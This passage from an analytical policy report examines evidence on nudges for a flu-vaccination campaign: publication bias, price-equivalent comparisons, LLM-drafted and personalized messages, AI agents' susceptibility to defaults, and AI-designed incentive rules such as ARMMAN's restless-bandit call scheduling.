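Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, object that average nudge effects include invalid tests and combine results that nobody can sensibly compare. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) similarly argues that an average cannot give the effect of any specific intervention. Szaszi and colleagues note that even under severe publication bias, 95% of effects in the model fall within 1.00 of an average of 0.08, a range that includes large benefits and large harms. They identify defaults as one of the few nudges with a good claim to a consistent effect. The flu agency therefore has a reason to test a default, such as an appointment booked in advance, alongside the reminder.

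### Why effects shrink

Publication bias distorts the record of what happened in a trial, but even a real effect can shrink when an agency repeats the intervention elsewhere. In *Scaling Nudges*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) identify two reasons for this, using 123 earlier trials and two of their own. Their two trials sent COVID-19 vaccination reminders to patients of UCLA Health, a large Californian provider.

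One reason is baseline motivation, or how inclined people already are to act. A reminder helps someone who meant to book and forgot, but does little for someone who distrusts the vaccine. Across the 123 trials, effects grew as take-up without a nudge rose toward 30% and shrank above that, presumably because few people were left to persuade. At UCLA Health, the reminders worked better on patients who had recently had a flu shot. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, likewise reports that how susceptible people are to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option.

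The other reason is how broadly researchers measure the outcome. Within four weeks, the first UCLA reminder raised patients' vaccinations at UCLA Health by 2.8 points, but their vaccinations anywhere in California by only 1.0 point. This means many of the extra patients vaccinated at UCLA Health would otherwise have gone to a pharmacy or another clinic. After eight weeks the statewide gain was 0.5 points and no longer statistically significant, so the reminder had mostly changed where and when people got a shot they were going to get anyway.

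In the flu campaign, an increase of 2.8 percentage points would mean 56,000 extra vaccinations, and an increase of 0.5 points would mean 10,000. An agency that counts only visits to its own clinics could report the larger number in good faith. Getting people vaccinated earlier still has some value, because a person vaccinated in October is protected before flu peaks, but the agency should count that benefit separately.

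Saccardo and colleagues use the same two factors to explain why similar reminders had no detectable effect in Rhode Island. Researchers there texted people who were still unvaccinated a month or two after every adult had become eligible, and tracked vaccinations across the state. Only 2% of those who received no text got a first dose during the study, compared with 31% in the UCLA trial. The flu agency's 30% baseline is close to the most favorable point, but only at the start of the season. By December, most of the adults who are willing to get a flu shot will have had one, and texting the rest will be more like texting people in the Rhode Island study.

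In Saccardo and colleagues' data, accounting for these two factors reduces the gap between academic and government trials by nearly half, from 5.7 to 3.0 points. This is not fully consistent with DellaVigna and Linos, who attribute 60 to 70% of the gap to selective publication. The explanations may overlap, since a narrow outcome makes a large effect more likely and a large effect is easier to publish. The evidence from the 123 trials is also only correlational, whereas the UCLA figures compare different measures of the same reminder's effect.

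If ordinary nudges have small effects, an obvious response is to improve them. California Policy Lab's *Interventions to Bolster Benefits Take-Up* (2025) describes four field experiments in which researchers tried this in California with 542,804 low-income people at risk of missing tax credits and pandemic stimulus payments. Simple outreach raised claims by 0.14 to 2 percentage points. The relative increase was 150% to over 500% because hardly anyone claimed without outreach. Each dollar spent on outreach led to between $50 and more than $8,000 in benefits.

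Refined wording, more precise targeting and more intensive contact added very little, and the intensive contact lost money. Agencies most often hope AI will improve wording and targeting. The California results suggest that sending any clear message achieves most of the gain, though they don't rule out that an LLM could find a much better message.

### Nudges converted into prices

A gain of 1 or 2 points may still be worth having, depending on what it would take to achieve it another way. *The Value of Behavioral Policies* (List, Rodemeier and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and price changes in five markets. It then asks how large a tax or subsidy would be needed to change behavior as much as the average nudge does.

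Dividing a nudge's percentage effect on demand by the price elasticity (the percentage change in demand when the price changes by 1%) gives what List and colleagues call the equivalent price change. The average electricity nudge cuts household use by 4.75%, and a 1% price rise cuts it by 0.45%, so the nudge is equivalent to a price rise of nearly 11%.

| Market | Average effect of nudges | Price elasticity | Equivalent price change |
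|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4.75% less use | 0.45 | 10.7% tax |
| Water | 6.53% less use | 0.38 | 17.3% price rise |
| Cigarettes | About 14% less demand | 0.49 | 28.1% tax |
| Alcohol | 19.10% less consumption | 0.57 | 34.2% price rise |
| Flu vaccination | 34.79% more vaccinations | 0.33 | 104.2% subsidy |

On these numbers, an average flu nudge raises vaccination as much as making a full-price vaccine free and paying people a small amount to get it. This is the weakest figure in the table because the elasticity rests on only 9 estimates, compared with 560 for alcohol. The conversion also assumes that people respond at the same rate to each further price cut until the vaccine is free, and that an elasticity measured in one group applies to nudges tested on another.

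The effect of the nudges themselves is also doubtful. A relative increase of 34.79% would raise the flu agency's vaccination rate from 30% to over 40%, or about 209,000 extra vaccinations. An estimate based on the health trials by the two US units is 14,600. List and colleagues drew their flu studies mainly from medical journals and found signs of publication bias in them. They report that correcting for this bias barely changes most of their estimates but makes them much less precise. Their correction cannot add the kind of unpublished trials that DellaVigna and Linos had access to.

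The method is still useful with a more cautious estimate. If the flu text adds 1.4 points to a 30% baseline, the relative gain is 4.7%, equivalent to a price cut of about 14%. List and colleagues put the price of a flu shot at $41, so the text has about the same effect as a discount of nearly $6. They also put the average cost of a flu nudge at $0.55 per person. At that rate, texting 2 million adults would cost $1.1 million, or about $39 for each extra vaccination. The discount would cost about $130 for each extra vaccination, because it would go to everyone who got a shot, including the 600,000 who would have paid full price.

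If the text adds only 0.5 points, each extra vaccination costs $110. That could still be worthwhile, because List and colleagues estimate that one shot is worth $153 to other people through reduced transmission. The agency can't subsidize its own shots by cutting the price, because they are already free. It would have to pay people to come, and the elasticity is based on only a few estimates, which are weak evidence of how people would respond to payment.

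A subsidy can produce more total benefit than a nudge even when the nudge costs less per vaccination. List and colleagues estimate that the first dollar spent on flu nudges produces about $62 in benefits, against $2.59 for a subsidy. But an agency soon runs out of people who will respond to a nudge, whereas it can keep raising a subsidy. At full scale, the subsidy produces $61 in benefits per person and the nudge $28. For electricity, the best tax produces $744 per household per year and the nudge $104. Taxes or subsidies produce more benefit than nudges in every market they studied except cigarettes.

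These welfare figures also assume that nudges work by correcting people's mistakes. Under that assumption, the average flu nudge works because people undervalue the shot by about $43, and everyone who responds is better off by that amount. Someone who had good reasons to skip the shot but gave in to persistent texting would also be counted as better off. When List and colleagues assumed that nudges correct only part of the mistake, prices still outperformed nudges in the same four markets, and now also outperformed them for cigarettes.

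### Whether nudges divert attention from larger reforms

The comparison with prices is relevant to an older criticism from within the field. The behavioral scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argued in 2023 that their colleagues had focused on helping individuals do better within existing rules (the "i-frame") and neglected the rules themselves (the "s-frame"). In a later article with a third author, they warned that policymakers tend to choose light-touch interventions for problems that may need stricter regulation, such as climate change and chronic disease. Sunstein and Thaler both published opposing views in 2023.

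List and colleagues' cost figures support the defenders of nudging, since a cheap text is a good use of the next dollar even if a subsidy would achieve more in total. But their totals also support the critics, because a government that chose an electricity nudge instead of a tax would give up most of the available benefit. List and colleagues agree that the critics' concern is warranted in several markets.

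List and colleagues find that adding a nudge to a well-set tax or subsidy usually gains little. For flu, the combination produces $65 per person, only $4 more than the subsidy alone. In the electricity studies that tested both, the groups that responded more to prices also responded more to nudges, so the savings from the two partly overlap.

None of this shows that nudges cause governments to drop larger reforms. The calculations estimate what is lost if they do, but whether they do depends on politics. A minister who cannot get an electricity tax through parliament gives up nothing by sending energy reports. But if the reports give her an excuse not to try, the critics are right that the nudge has displaced a larger reform.

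The flu agency cannot impose taxes, so its structural options are evening clinics, workplace vaccination and more pharmacies. It should use the same vaccination records to estimate the cost per extra vaccination for each option, and compare that with the $39 to $110 for the text message.

### When an AI agent makes the choice

All of these estimates concern people who read a message and decide for themselves. Some people now leave such decisions to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking for them. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) tested fourteen LLMs on a game that researchers had already run with human players. Each player chooses among several baskets of prizes with hidden values, and can pay to uncover a value before choosing.

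In one version, the game offered a default basket at the start. People chose that basket 88% of the time when it was offered as the default and 51% of the time when it wasn't. Four of the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, accepted the default every time. This often worked well because a simple rule had picked a fairly good basket, but the models also accepted it in rounds where it was a bad choice.

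The problem was clearer with suggestions, because the game suggested a basket at random. People took an early suggestion 35% of the time, and eight of the models took it significantly more often. When the suggestion came after a first choice, people took it 25% of the time, while many models took it between 42% and 77% of the time. A few models took it less often than people did, including o3 Mini at 7%. Most models earned less than people did in these rounds.

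The strongest reasoning models, among them GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, responded to defaults and suggestions about as much as people did, though this depended on how much computation they used. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time. A low reasoning setting cost nearly 30 times as much in that test, and a medium one about 100 times. Cherep and colleagues tested no model newer than 2025, and a game with baskets is much simpler than a real booking site, so the exact rates will not carry over to current agents. The tendency of models on cheap settings to follow nudges is more likely to last, since companies that run agents have a reason to save on computation.

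Sellers may already be adapting to AI agents. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, analyzed over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace. After ChatGPT's release, the text of new listings better predicted which products an AI model would select, while a study with human readers found little or no change. The data are observational, and sellers may simply have copied listings that sold well.

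If adults let AI assistants handle their messages, assistants running on cheap models might confirm nearly every advance appointment an agency offers in its flu campaign. Bookings would rise sharply without anyone intending it, and clinics would hold places for people who never decided to come.

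## Drafting messages with a language model

The California experiments found little gain from refining the wording of a message, but they left open whether an LLM could write a much better one. Most research on LLM-written messages records only what readers say after reading them. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent weekly LLM-written advice to students in Beijing dormitories and tracked their actual use of electricity and hot water.

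### How the Beijing system writes a message

An official who needs one text can ask a chatbot for it. The Beijing system's task was harder because it had to write a different message for each student every week. It did this in four stages.

It began with usage analysis, summarizing the student's recent electricity and shower use, the trend, and how that use compared with that of participants of the same gender and level of study. In the profiling stage, it updated a profile of the student that combined a baseline survey with consumption records, earlier advice and any comments the student had made on that advice. Students never saw this profile, which served only as input to the later stages.

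The third stage produced suggestions. Before the trial, the researchers had turned 3,219 public documents about saving electricity and hot water into a library of short records, each listing a behavior, the appliance or setting, a strategy and a suggested wording. They checked 500 of the records by hand. GLM-4-Plus, a Chinese LLM, retrieved the records that fitted the student, and the system added ideas from an LLM's general knowledge. It then chose from all of these by feasibility, relevance and likely savings. Looking up documents and writing from them in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation.

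Finally, a model from OpenAI's o1 family set the suggestion in an everyday scene and put the savings in familiar terms. A message might ask a student to picture ending tonight's shower two minutes early, then give the water saved over a month of such showers as a number of full buckets. The system called these figures approximate because it had only estimated the savings.

The prompts prohibited unsafe or unhygienic advice. A researcher also checked every suggestion before it went out, which is feasible with 78 recipients a week, and found none that needed to be blocked.

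The flu agency could use the same structure with much less personal data. Vaccination records would replace the meter readings, and the library would hold remedies for common obstacles. The last stage would turn "evening appointments are available" into "Elm Street clinic is open until 8 on Thursdays."

### What happened to electricity and hot water

Li and colleagues recruited 233 students and recorded four weeks of normal use. From December 12, 2024, a chatbot on the messaging app WeChat sent them five weekly rounds of messages. The researchers had randomly assigned the students to three groups:

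- The text group (77 students) got a link to a written usage report, which they opened with a personal code.
- The image group (78) got the same report as a picture in the chat.
- The personalized group (78) got the picture along with the suggestion, the everyday scene and the translated savings.

The personalized group therefore differed from the text group in both format and content, so only the comparison with the image group isolates the effect of personalizing the content. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the type of message had no effect.

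| Comparison | What differs | Electricity, per room per day | Hot water, per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized against text | Format and advice | 0.56 kWh less (p = 0.014) | 3.6 liters less (p = 0.087) |
| Personalized against image | Advice | 0.49 kWh less (p = 0.023) | 1.0 liter less (p = 0.627) |
| Image against text | Format | 0.07 kWh less (p = 0.793) | 2.6 liters less (p = 0.197) |

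The advice accounted for nearly all of the gain for electricity. For hot water, most of the apparent gain came from the picture, and the effect of the advice could easily be zero. Li and colleagues suggest that people can switch off an unused light without giving anything up, whereas a shorter shower is less comfortable.

The personalized group used 32.4% less electricity than in the baseline weeks, but the text group also cut its use by 14.1% without the LLM. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have overstated the LLM's effect. The difference between the two groups was 18.3 percentage points.

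Even the comparison with the image group doesn't show that tailoring helped. No group received untailored tips on saving electricity, which might have worked just as well. The timing also gives little evidence that the weekly updating helped. The personalized group's cumulative advantage over the text group rose from 8.4 points after one message to 18.3 after two, then stayed about level while the system kept learning about each student.

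The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. For comparison, the average electricity nudge in the review by List and colleagues cut use by 4.75%. Li and colleagues excluded students with too many missing or invalid entries, which left 169 for electricity and 166 for hot water, or about 56 per group. With groups this small, chance may have enlarged the measured effect, as in the small journal trials. The electricity result held up when the researchers tested whether selective dropout could explain it.

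The students were paid volunteers on one campus who typed in their own readings from the university's website. In a four-week pilot, the researchers compared such entries with screenshots and found no systematic errors, so they didn't collect screenshots in the main trial. The pilot is good evidence against careless typing but weaker evidence against deliberate underreporting, because a student who has just received personal advice has more reason to want to look thrifty.

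The system also cost about $8 per student to run on 2024 models over five weeks, but saved only about $2 worth of electricity and water. At $1.60 per message, one round for the flu agency's 2 million adults would cost $3.2 million, nearly three times the $1.1 million estimated earlier for an ordinary text campaign. Prices for comparable models have since dropped sharply, and a short flu text takes less computation than a weekly energy report.

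### Whether LLMs write more persuasively than people

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022, using messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a text. Compared with an unrelated text, the LLM's messages raised support by 3.6 points for a public smoking ban, 1.8 points for an assault weapons ban and 3.2 points across four other policies.

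In the two experiments that included human writers, members of the public competing for a $100 bonus did about as well as the LLM, with gains of 3.4 and 2.4 points. In another condition, people picked the most promising of five LLM drafts. Their picks did 0.9 points better than unselected drafts, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). An official who chooses among drafts may improve the result a little.

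*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found a similar result with later models included, up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between LLMs and people (0.02 standard deviations). Results varied widely between studies, and the search for studies ended in May 2025.

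Newer models have been more persuasive than humans in conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chatbots changed views on immigration more than a short video of a human advocate did, though this compares a dialogue with a one-way message. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), where AI systems and elite competitive debaters both argued with members of the public by text. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

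That advantage depended on how much the AI wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply against the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had practiced against it. A flu text has room for one or two claims, so there is little reason to expect the same advantage there. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 in follow-ups five to ten months later.

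*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) provides the closest evidence on text messages. Participants read charity appeals of at most 280 characters and divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six charities. In one experiment, the average appeal by GPT-4.5 received 14.2% of the bonus, compared with 12.7% for appeals by students and graduates trained in behavioral science. In another, the figures were 13.3% for GPT-4.5 and 10.5% for lay writers with a financial incentive. Both differences amount to a fraction of a cent, and none of the human writers were professional fundraisers.

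The flu agency should therefore keep its estimate of 1.4 percentage points when an LLM writes the text. The stronger reason to use an LLM is that it can produce twenty versions in several languages in an afternoon.

### How drafts go wrong

Many drafts from language models are correct but generic. The Behavioural Insights Team built a trial tool that applies two of its standard checklists, EAST and COM-B. EAST is used to check whether an action is easy, attractive, social and timely, and COM-B is used to find gaps in capability, opportunity and motivation. In the team's early experience, the tool listed the more obvious barriers and solutions well, but was "probably not giving you the killer behavioural insight". The team uses it to get through the standard ideas quickly.

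A language model asked why people miss flu shots will probably list forgetting, inconvenience and worry about side effects. It can't account for a local cause, such as a bus route that stopped running in September, unless someone supplies that information. A list that would apply equally well to any other city is a sign that the model needs local material, such as call-center notes and complaints.

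Invented evidence is more dangerous because it looks like expertise. A model may justify a draft by citing a trial that never took place, or a real paper that tested something else. *Identifying Evidence-Based Nudges in Biomedical Literature with Large Language Models* (Chauhan, Seidman and colleagues, 2026) found that even models given real papers to read sometimes reported interventions that the papers did not contain, especially where the descriptions were vague.

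An agency cannot rely on recipients to notice false claims, so a campaign that draws no complaints may still be spreading errors. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

Personalized drafts can also fall back on stereotypes. A model given only a recipient's age and gender may write to a 70-year-old woman about grandchildren and frailty. Caffier and colleagues tested a related problem by tailoring appeals to age, gender, politics and religiosity, and showing some people appeals written for a different profile. In their second experiment, readers rated the LLM's mismatched appeals at 4.55 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 4.94 for its generic ones. Mismatched appeals by human writers showed no such drop, perhaps because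 the LLM had relied more heavily on the profile. The experiment did not measure stereotyping, which can offend even when the profile is right.

The benefit of correct tailoring is uncertain. In Caffier and colleagues' first experiment, correctly tailored appeals brought no more donations than a generic one. In the second, tailored appeals received 13.7% of the bonus and generic ones 11.1%. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports that tailored LLM messages on political issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. An agency with doubtful data about its recipients is better off sending everyone the generic text. If it does personalize, a reviewer can change one attribute in a profile, such as gender, and compare the two drafts. The reviewer should remove any difference unrelated to getting a flu shot.

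Embellishment is harder to spot because the draft starts from a true claim. For example, "the vaccine lowers your risk of serious illness" can become "the vaccine keeps you out of the hospital." Each rewrite can make a claim slightly stronger, and an editor who sees only the latest version has no earlier one to compare it with.

### Retrieving ideas from published trials

One remedy for both generic ideas and invented evidence is to make the model draw on studies that someone has already checked. Chauhan and colleagues built a system to assemble such a collection for Agile Nudge+, a platform for designing behavioral interventions in health care. A keyword search narrowed about 8 million articles in PubMed, the biomedical database, to 440,000. The system then scored each article on how closely its vocabulary matched a list of behavioral science terms, added a bonus for telling phrases such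 as "choice architecture", and kept about 81,000.

An LLM with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, screened the title, abstract and introduction of each remaining article. It classified about 12,000 articles as describing a nudge and recorded the type of nudge, the bias it targeted and the behavior it was meant to change.

To measure accuracy, an expert labeled 197 of the flagged articles without seeing the model's answers, and found that only 86 described real nudges. The researchers ran several versions of the classifier on these 197 articles. Precision is the share of flagged articles that describe real nudges, and recall is the share of real nudges the classifier finds.

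| Method | Precision | Recall | Of the 86 real nudges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over title, abstract and introduction | 0.63 | 0.72 | Finds about 62, with about 36 false alarms |
| Majority vote over seven passes | 1.00 | 0.12 | Finds about 10, with no false alarms |

A single pass suits a researcher who will read every result. The seven-pass vote is safer if the results go straight into a drafting system, but it discards nearly nine in ten real nudges. Recall is probably lower than measured for both methods, because the test used only articles the system had already flagged, and nobody counted the nudges it had missed in the rest of PubMed.

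The system also doesn't record how well each nudge worked. A model that draws on this collection can recommend a reminder that had no effect in the very trial it cites. Even with effect sizes added, the collection would still reflect the journals' publication bias. An agency that builds its own library should store the effect, the comparator and the number of participants with each entry, and include unpublished government trials where it can get them.

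### Fixing the facts and varying the framing

Retrieval can improve the ideas behind a draft, but the model may still overstate them. A second remedy is to supply the facts and let the model change only how it presents them. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, tried this with 529 people choosing an instant coffee or a hotel. Each person saw four options that matched their stated preferences. Two of the options had a verified environmental attribute, such as recyclable packaging or a Green Key certificate.

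The prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 specified two sentences of at most 50 words in total. One explained how the option fitted the person's preferences. For the other, the prompt had a slot for the verified attribute and an instruction to name it plainly, describe its benefit, or say that similar customers had chosen the product because of it.

When the explanations did not mention the environment, 51% of people chose one of the greener options. Naming the attribute plainly raised this to 54%, which was not a significant change. Describing the benefit raised it to 69%, and mentioning other customers raised it to 67%. The choices were hypothetical, so real purchases might change less.

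Halimeh and colleagues then audited 790 explanations. An LLM from a different company compared each environmental claim with the verified attribute, and two researchers checked a sample by hand. In the audit, 99.2% of the explanations were judged to be supported. The other six embellished the attribute, for example by changing "recyclable packaging" to packaging that "will be recycled rather than ending up in landfill".

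The audit as described did not cover claims about what other people do. One explanation included the claim that "many guests booking in this area" had chosen a hotel for its Green Key certification. The environmental fact was fixed, but the claim about other guests was unsupported, because the prompt gave the model the user's preferences and the hotel's attributes but no data on what guests had done. The flu agency could easily make the same mistake. If it asks for a message about what others do, a model may well write "Most of your neighbors have had their flu shot," which is false in a population where 30% get one.

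To keep unsupported claims out of its messages, the agency can write a fact sheet before drafting begins. The sheet would list the clinic's address and hours, the price, the risk of flu by age group and the rate of side effects, each with a source. The model leaves marked gaps for the address, dates and numbers, and ordinary software fills them in, so the model can't get them wrong. A reviewer then underlines every remaining claim in the draft, including claims about other people, and deletes any that the sheet doesn't support.

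Keeping the facts the same across drafts also makes it easier to learn from comparing them. In Halimeh and colleagues' experiment, the texts that described a benefit included claims that the plain ones didn't. One described a certified hotel as "helping preserve the planet for generations to come". Some of the increase from 54% to 69% may therefore have come from the extra claims rather than the framing. If one of the agency's flu texts mentions that the shot is free and another doesn't, a difference in uptake could likewise come from mentioning the price.

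## Letting an AI set incentives or choose whom to contact

An AI system can influence people without writing to them, by setting a tax or a reward, or by deciding who gets a phone call when there are too few staff to call everyone. The flu agency might use one to set the size of a vaccination voucher or to pick which patients a nurse should phone. An official can read a text message before it goes out, but the effects of a payment rule only become clear once people start responding to it.

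### A redistribution rule trained on players' votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, had an AI system design a rule for sharing money, to win votes from the people it applied to. In each round of a four-player online game, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10, depending on the game. Each player decided how many coins to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among the players.

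Suppose the richest player puts in 5 of her 10 coins, and the others each put in both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three standard rules would divide it as follows.

| Rule | Basis for each player's share | Richest player gets | Each other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

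Each rule has a drawback. With equal shares, a player gets back only 0.4 of every coin she puts in, so people contribute less and less. The libertarian rule rewards contributions but keeps the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richest player starts the round with 10 coins and ends with 7.5, so she has little reason to contribute.

Koster and colleagues looked for a better rule by recording real games and training neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players, tested it on new people, and repeated the process with the new data. The resulting rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins.

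Real players then chose between the AI's rule and one alternative. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal games, it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule. The AI's rule also won 63.3% of votes against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned money for each vote.

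The data on real behavior mattered. Koster and colleagues trained another rule on simulated players who cared only about their own winnings. In unequal games, that rule paid mainly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left the whole group with less. 57.2% of people preferred the rule trained on human data.

A rule that maximizes votes can still treat a minority badly. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger and describe their method as a way to do research, "not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere".

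### Tax schedules from a simulated economy

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, used a similar approach to search for tax rates, but without human players. In their simulation, four or ten AI agents collected wood and stone, traded them and built houses. An AI planner set the tax rates at the start of each of ten simulated years and shared the revenue equally. The agents and the planner learned by trial and error. Because each change in the tax rates changed what was best for the agents, Zheng and colleagues let the agents practice under random taxes before the planner began to learn.

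The researchers gave the planner one of two goals: the agents' average well-being, with more weight on those with low incomes, or equality multiplied by productivity.

They compared the results with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax rate at each level of income:

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the value society places on an extra dollar for people above that income, compared with a dollar for the average person. The number a describes how quickly people become rarer as incomes rise, and e is how strongly people's income responds to taxes. If G is 0.2, a is 2 and e is 0.25, the best tax rate is 62%, but it falls to 44% if e is 0.5. The best rate therefore depends heavily on e, which is hard to measure.

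In a very simple economy, the AI planner arrived at nearly the same tax rates as the formula. In the fuller simulation with four agents, it did 8% better than the formula on well-being and 12% better on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The formula did worse partly because it doesn't account for trade between people. In the simulation, raising the tax rate in a high bracket led the best builder to buy less wood and stone, which lowered the incomes of the two least skilled agents, even though they earned too little to be in that bracket.

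Some of the AI's tax schedules would be hard to defend in public. One taxed middle incomes at higher rates than low or high incomes. Zheng and colleagues say the economies are too complex to explain the schedules intuitively, and that the results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy".

### Language models as tax planners

Both of these systems used neural networks built for the purpose, but researchers have since given the same task to LLMs. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers. Each was played by a small LLM, which was given a short biography and an earning ability drawn from US census data, and chose how many hours to work. Another copy of the model acted as the planner, reviewing the results and proposing changes to the US federal tax rates. Its goal was to maximize the sum of the workers' well-being, again weighted toward low incomes.

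The abstract reports an improvement over Saez's approach, but in the detailed results a tuned schedule in the style of Saez did better than the LLM's. Compared with current US rates, the tuned schedule raised simulated welfare by 114% and the LLM's raised it by 93%. The Saez schedule also did better in a simpler version with three tax brackets. However, Karten and colleagues found the tuned schedules by starting from the LLM's solution and improving it, so the LLM contributed to those results. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports a clearer success, in which an LLM-designed tax produced the best outcome of four systems, including Saez's.

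None of these percentages predicts what would happen in a real country. In one version of Karten and colleagues' simulation, an LLM judges whether each worker is satisfied with her taxes, and a tax rate that is off by one bracket cuts her well-being in half. That penalty is an assumption, and a different one could change which tax schedule scores best. The workers' skills also never change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly notes that the AI Economist's advantage depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people not responding in ways the model leaves out. Real taxpayers can respond by moving abroad, working for cash or hiring an accountant.

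Even a perfect simulation could not determine which goal a government should pursue. In Zheng and colleagues' ten-agent economy, two different goals led to different tax schedules, and choosing between them is a political decision. Holding a vote inside the simulation does not settle that choice either. When Karten and colleagues let three simulated workers elect the planner, two kept electing each other, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

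Simulations are more useful for finding loopholes. In Zheng and colleagues' simulation, high earners learned to shift income between years so that more of it fell into low tax brackets, although nobody had programmed them to. Suppose the flu agency plans to pay $20 to anyone still unvaccinated on December 1 who then gets a shot. Simulated patients might learn to wait until December, and the agency could fix the rule before real patients did the same. The agency would still need to try the new rule on a small number of real people, and someone with legal authority would have to adopt it.

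### Choosing which mothers get a live call

AI systems that decide whom to contact have been in use for several years. The Indian nonprofit ARMMAN sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22% of the women drop out within three months. Health workers can phone them to encourage them to keep listening, but have time to call only a few hundred a week.

ARMMAN chooses these mothers with a restless bandit. This algorithm chooses among people, while other bandit algorithms choose among messages. "Restless" means that people's situations change even if nobody contacts them. Each week, the system classifies a mother as "engaging" if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise. A model uses data such as her age, education and income to estimate how likely she is to move between these states with and without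 a call.

The best mother to call may not be the one most likely to drop out. Suppose a call would raise one mother's chance of listening next week from 85% to 88%, a second's from 30% to 55%, and a third's from 5% to 7%. The system would call the second mother because her chance would rise the most, by 25 points, even though the third is at greater risk.

The real calculation also takes later weeks into account. It adds a hypothetical reward for not calling a mother, and finds the smallest reward that would make not calling her as good as calling her. This is her Whittle index, named after the mathematician Peter Whittle. Each week, health workers call the mothers with the highest indices.

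*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) tested the system on 23,003 mothers over seven weeks. One group got no extra calls. In the second, health workers went through the list in order, and in the third, the bandit chose whom to call. The last two groups got the same number of calls, about 225 a week. The table gives the reduction in "engagement drops", the number of weeks in which mothers who had been listening stopped.

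| Comparison | Reduction in engagement drops | p |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit against no extra calls | 32.0% | 0.044 |
| Calling in order against no extra calls | 5.2% | 0.740 |
| Bandit against calling in order | 28.3% | 0.098 |

The comparison between the bandit and calling in order matters most, because it separates the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the calls. The difference is large but not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

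The original model was trained to predict every mother's behavior as accurately as possible, including that of mothers nobody would ever call. A newer method, decision-focused learning, trains the model to produce good calling decisions instead. In a trial with 9,000 mothers, it reduced drops in engagement by 31% compared with no calls, while the older method reduced them by 10%. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program has used the system since April 2022 and that it has benefited more than 350,000 mothers.

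### Whether the calls improved health

The program aims to make mothers and babies healthier, and listening to its messages is only a proxy for that. So in *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 34,453 mothers and surveyed some of them after they had given birth. Of the mothers who got a call, 30.6% were still taking calcium pills, compared with 24.4% of similar mothers in the control group (p = 0.041). For iron pills, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4% (p = 0.098).

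This evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the survey's 23 questions showed no significant difference, and chance alone would probably produce about one that did. The results above also leave out the last of three groups of mothers. Dasgupta and colleagues found no significant effect in that group and suggest that those mothers were already listening more.

The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the calls. The treated group included only mothers who answered a health worker's call, about 77% of those selected. Nobody had called the control group at that stage, so it still included mothers who would not have answered. Dasgupta and colleagues matched the two groups on the Whittle index, but a mother who answers such a call may also be more likely to take her pills.

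The most significant result, on the baby's birth weight, is hard to interpret. Dasgupta and colleagues treat it as a measure of what mothers knew, but an answer scored as correct only if the weight was 2.5 kilograms or more. A mother who correctly reported a lighter baby would have scored zero. When asked directly whether they knew the weight, about 99% of mothers in both groups said yes.

The evidence is good that the calls kept more mothers listening, but only suggestive that they changed health behavior. The health trial had no group that got calls in list order, so it does not show whether the AI's choices improved health more than a simple list would have.

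### Turning a plain-language priority into a reward function

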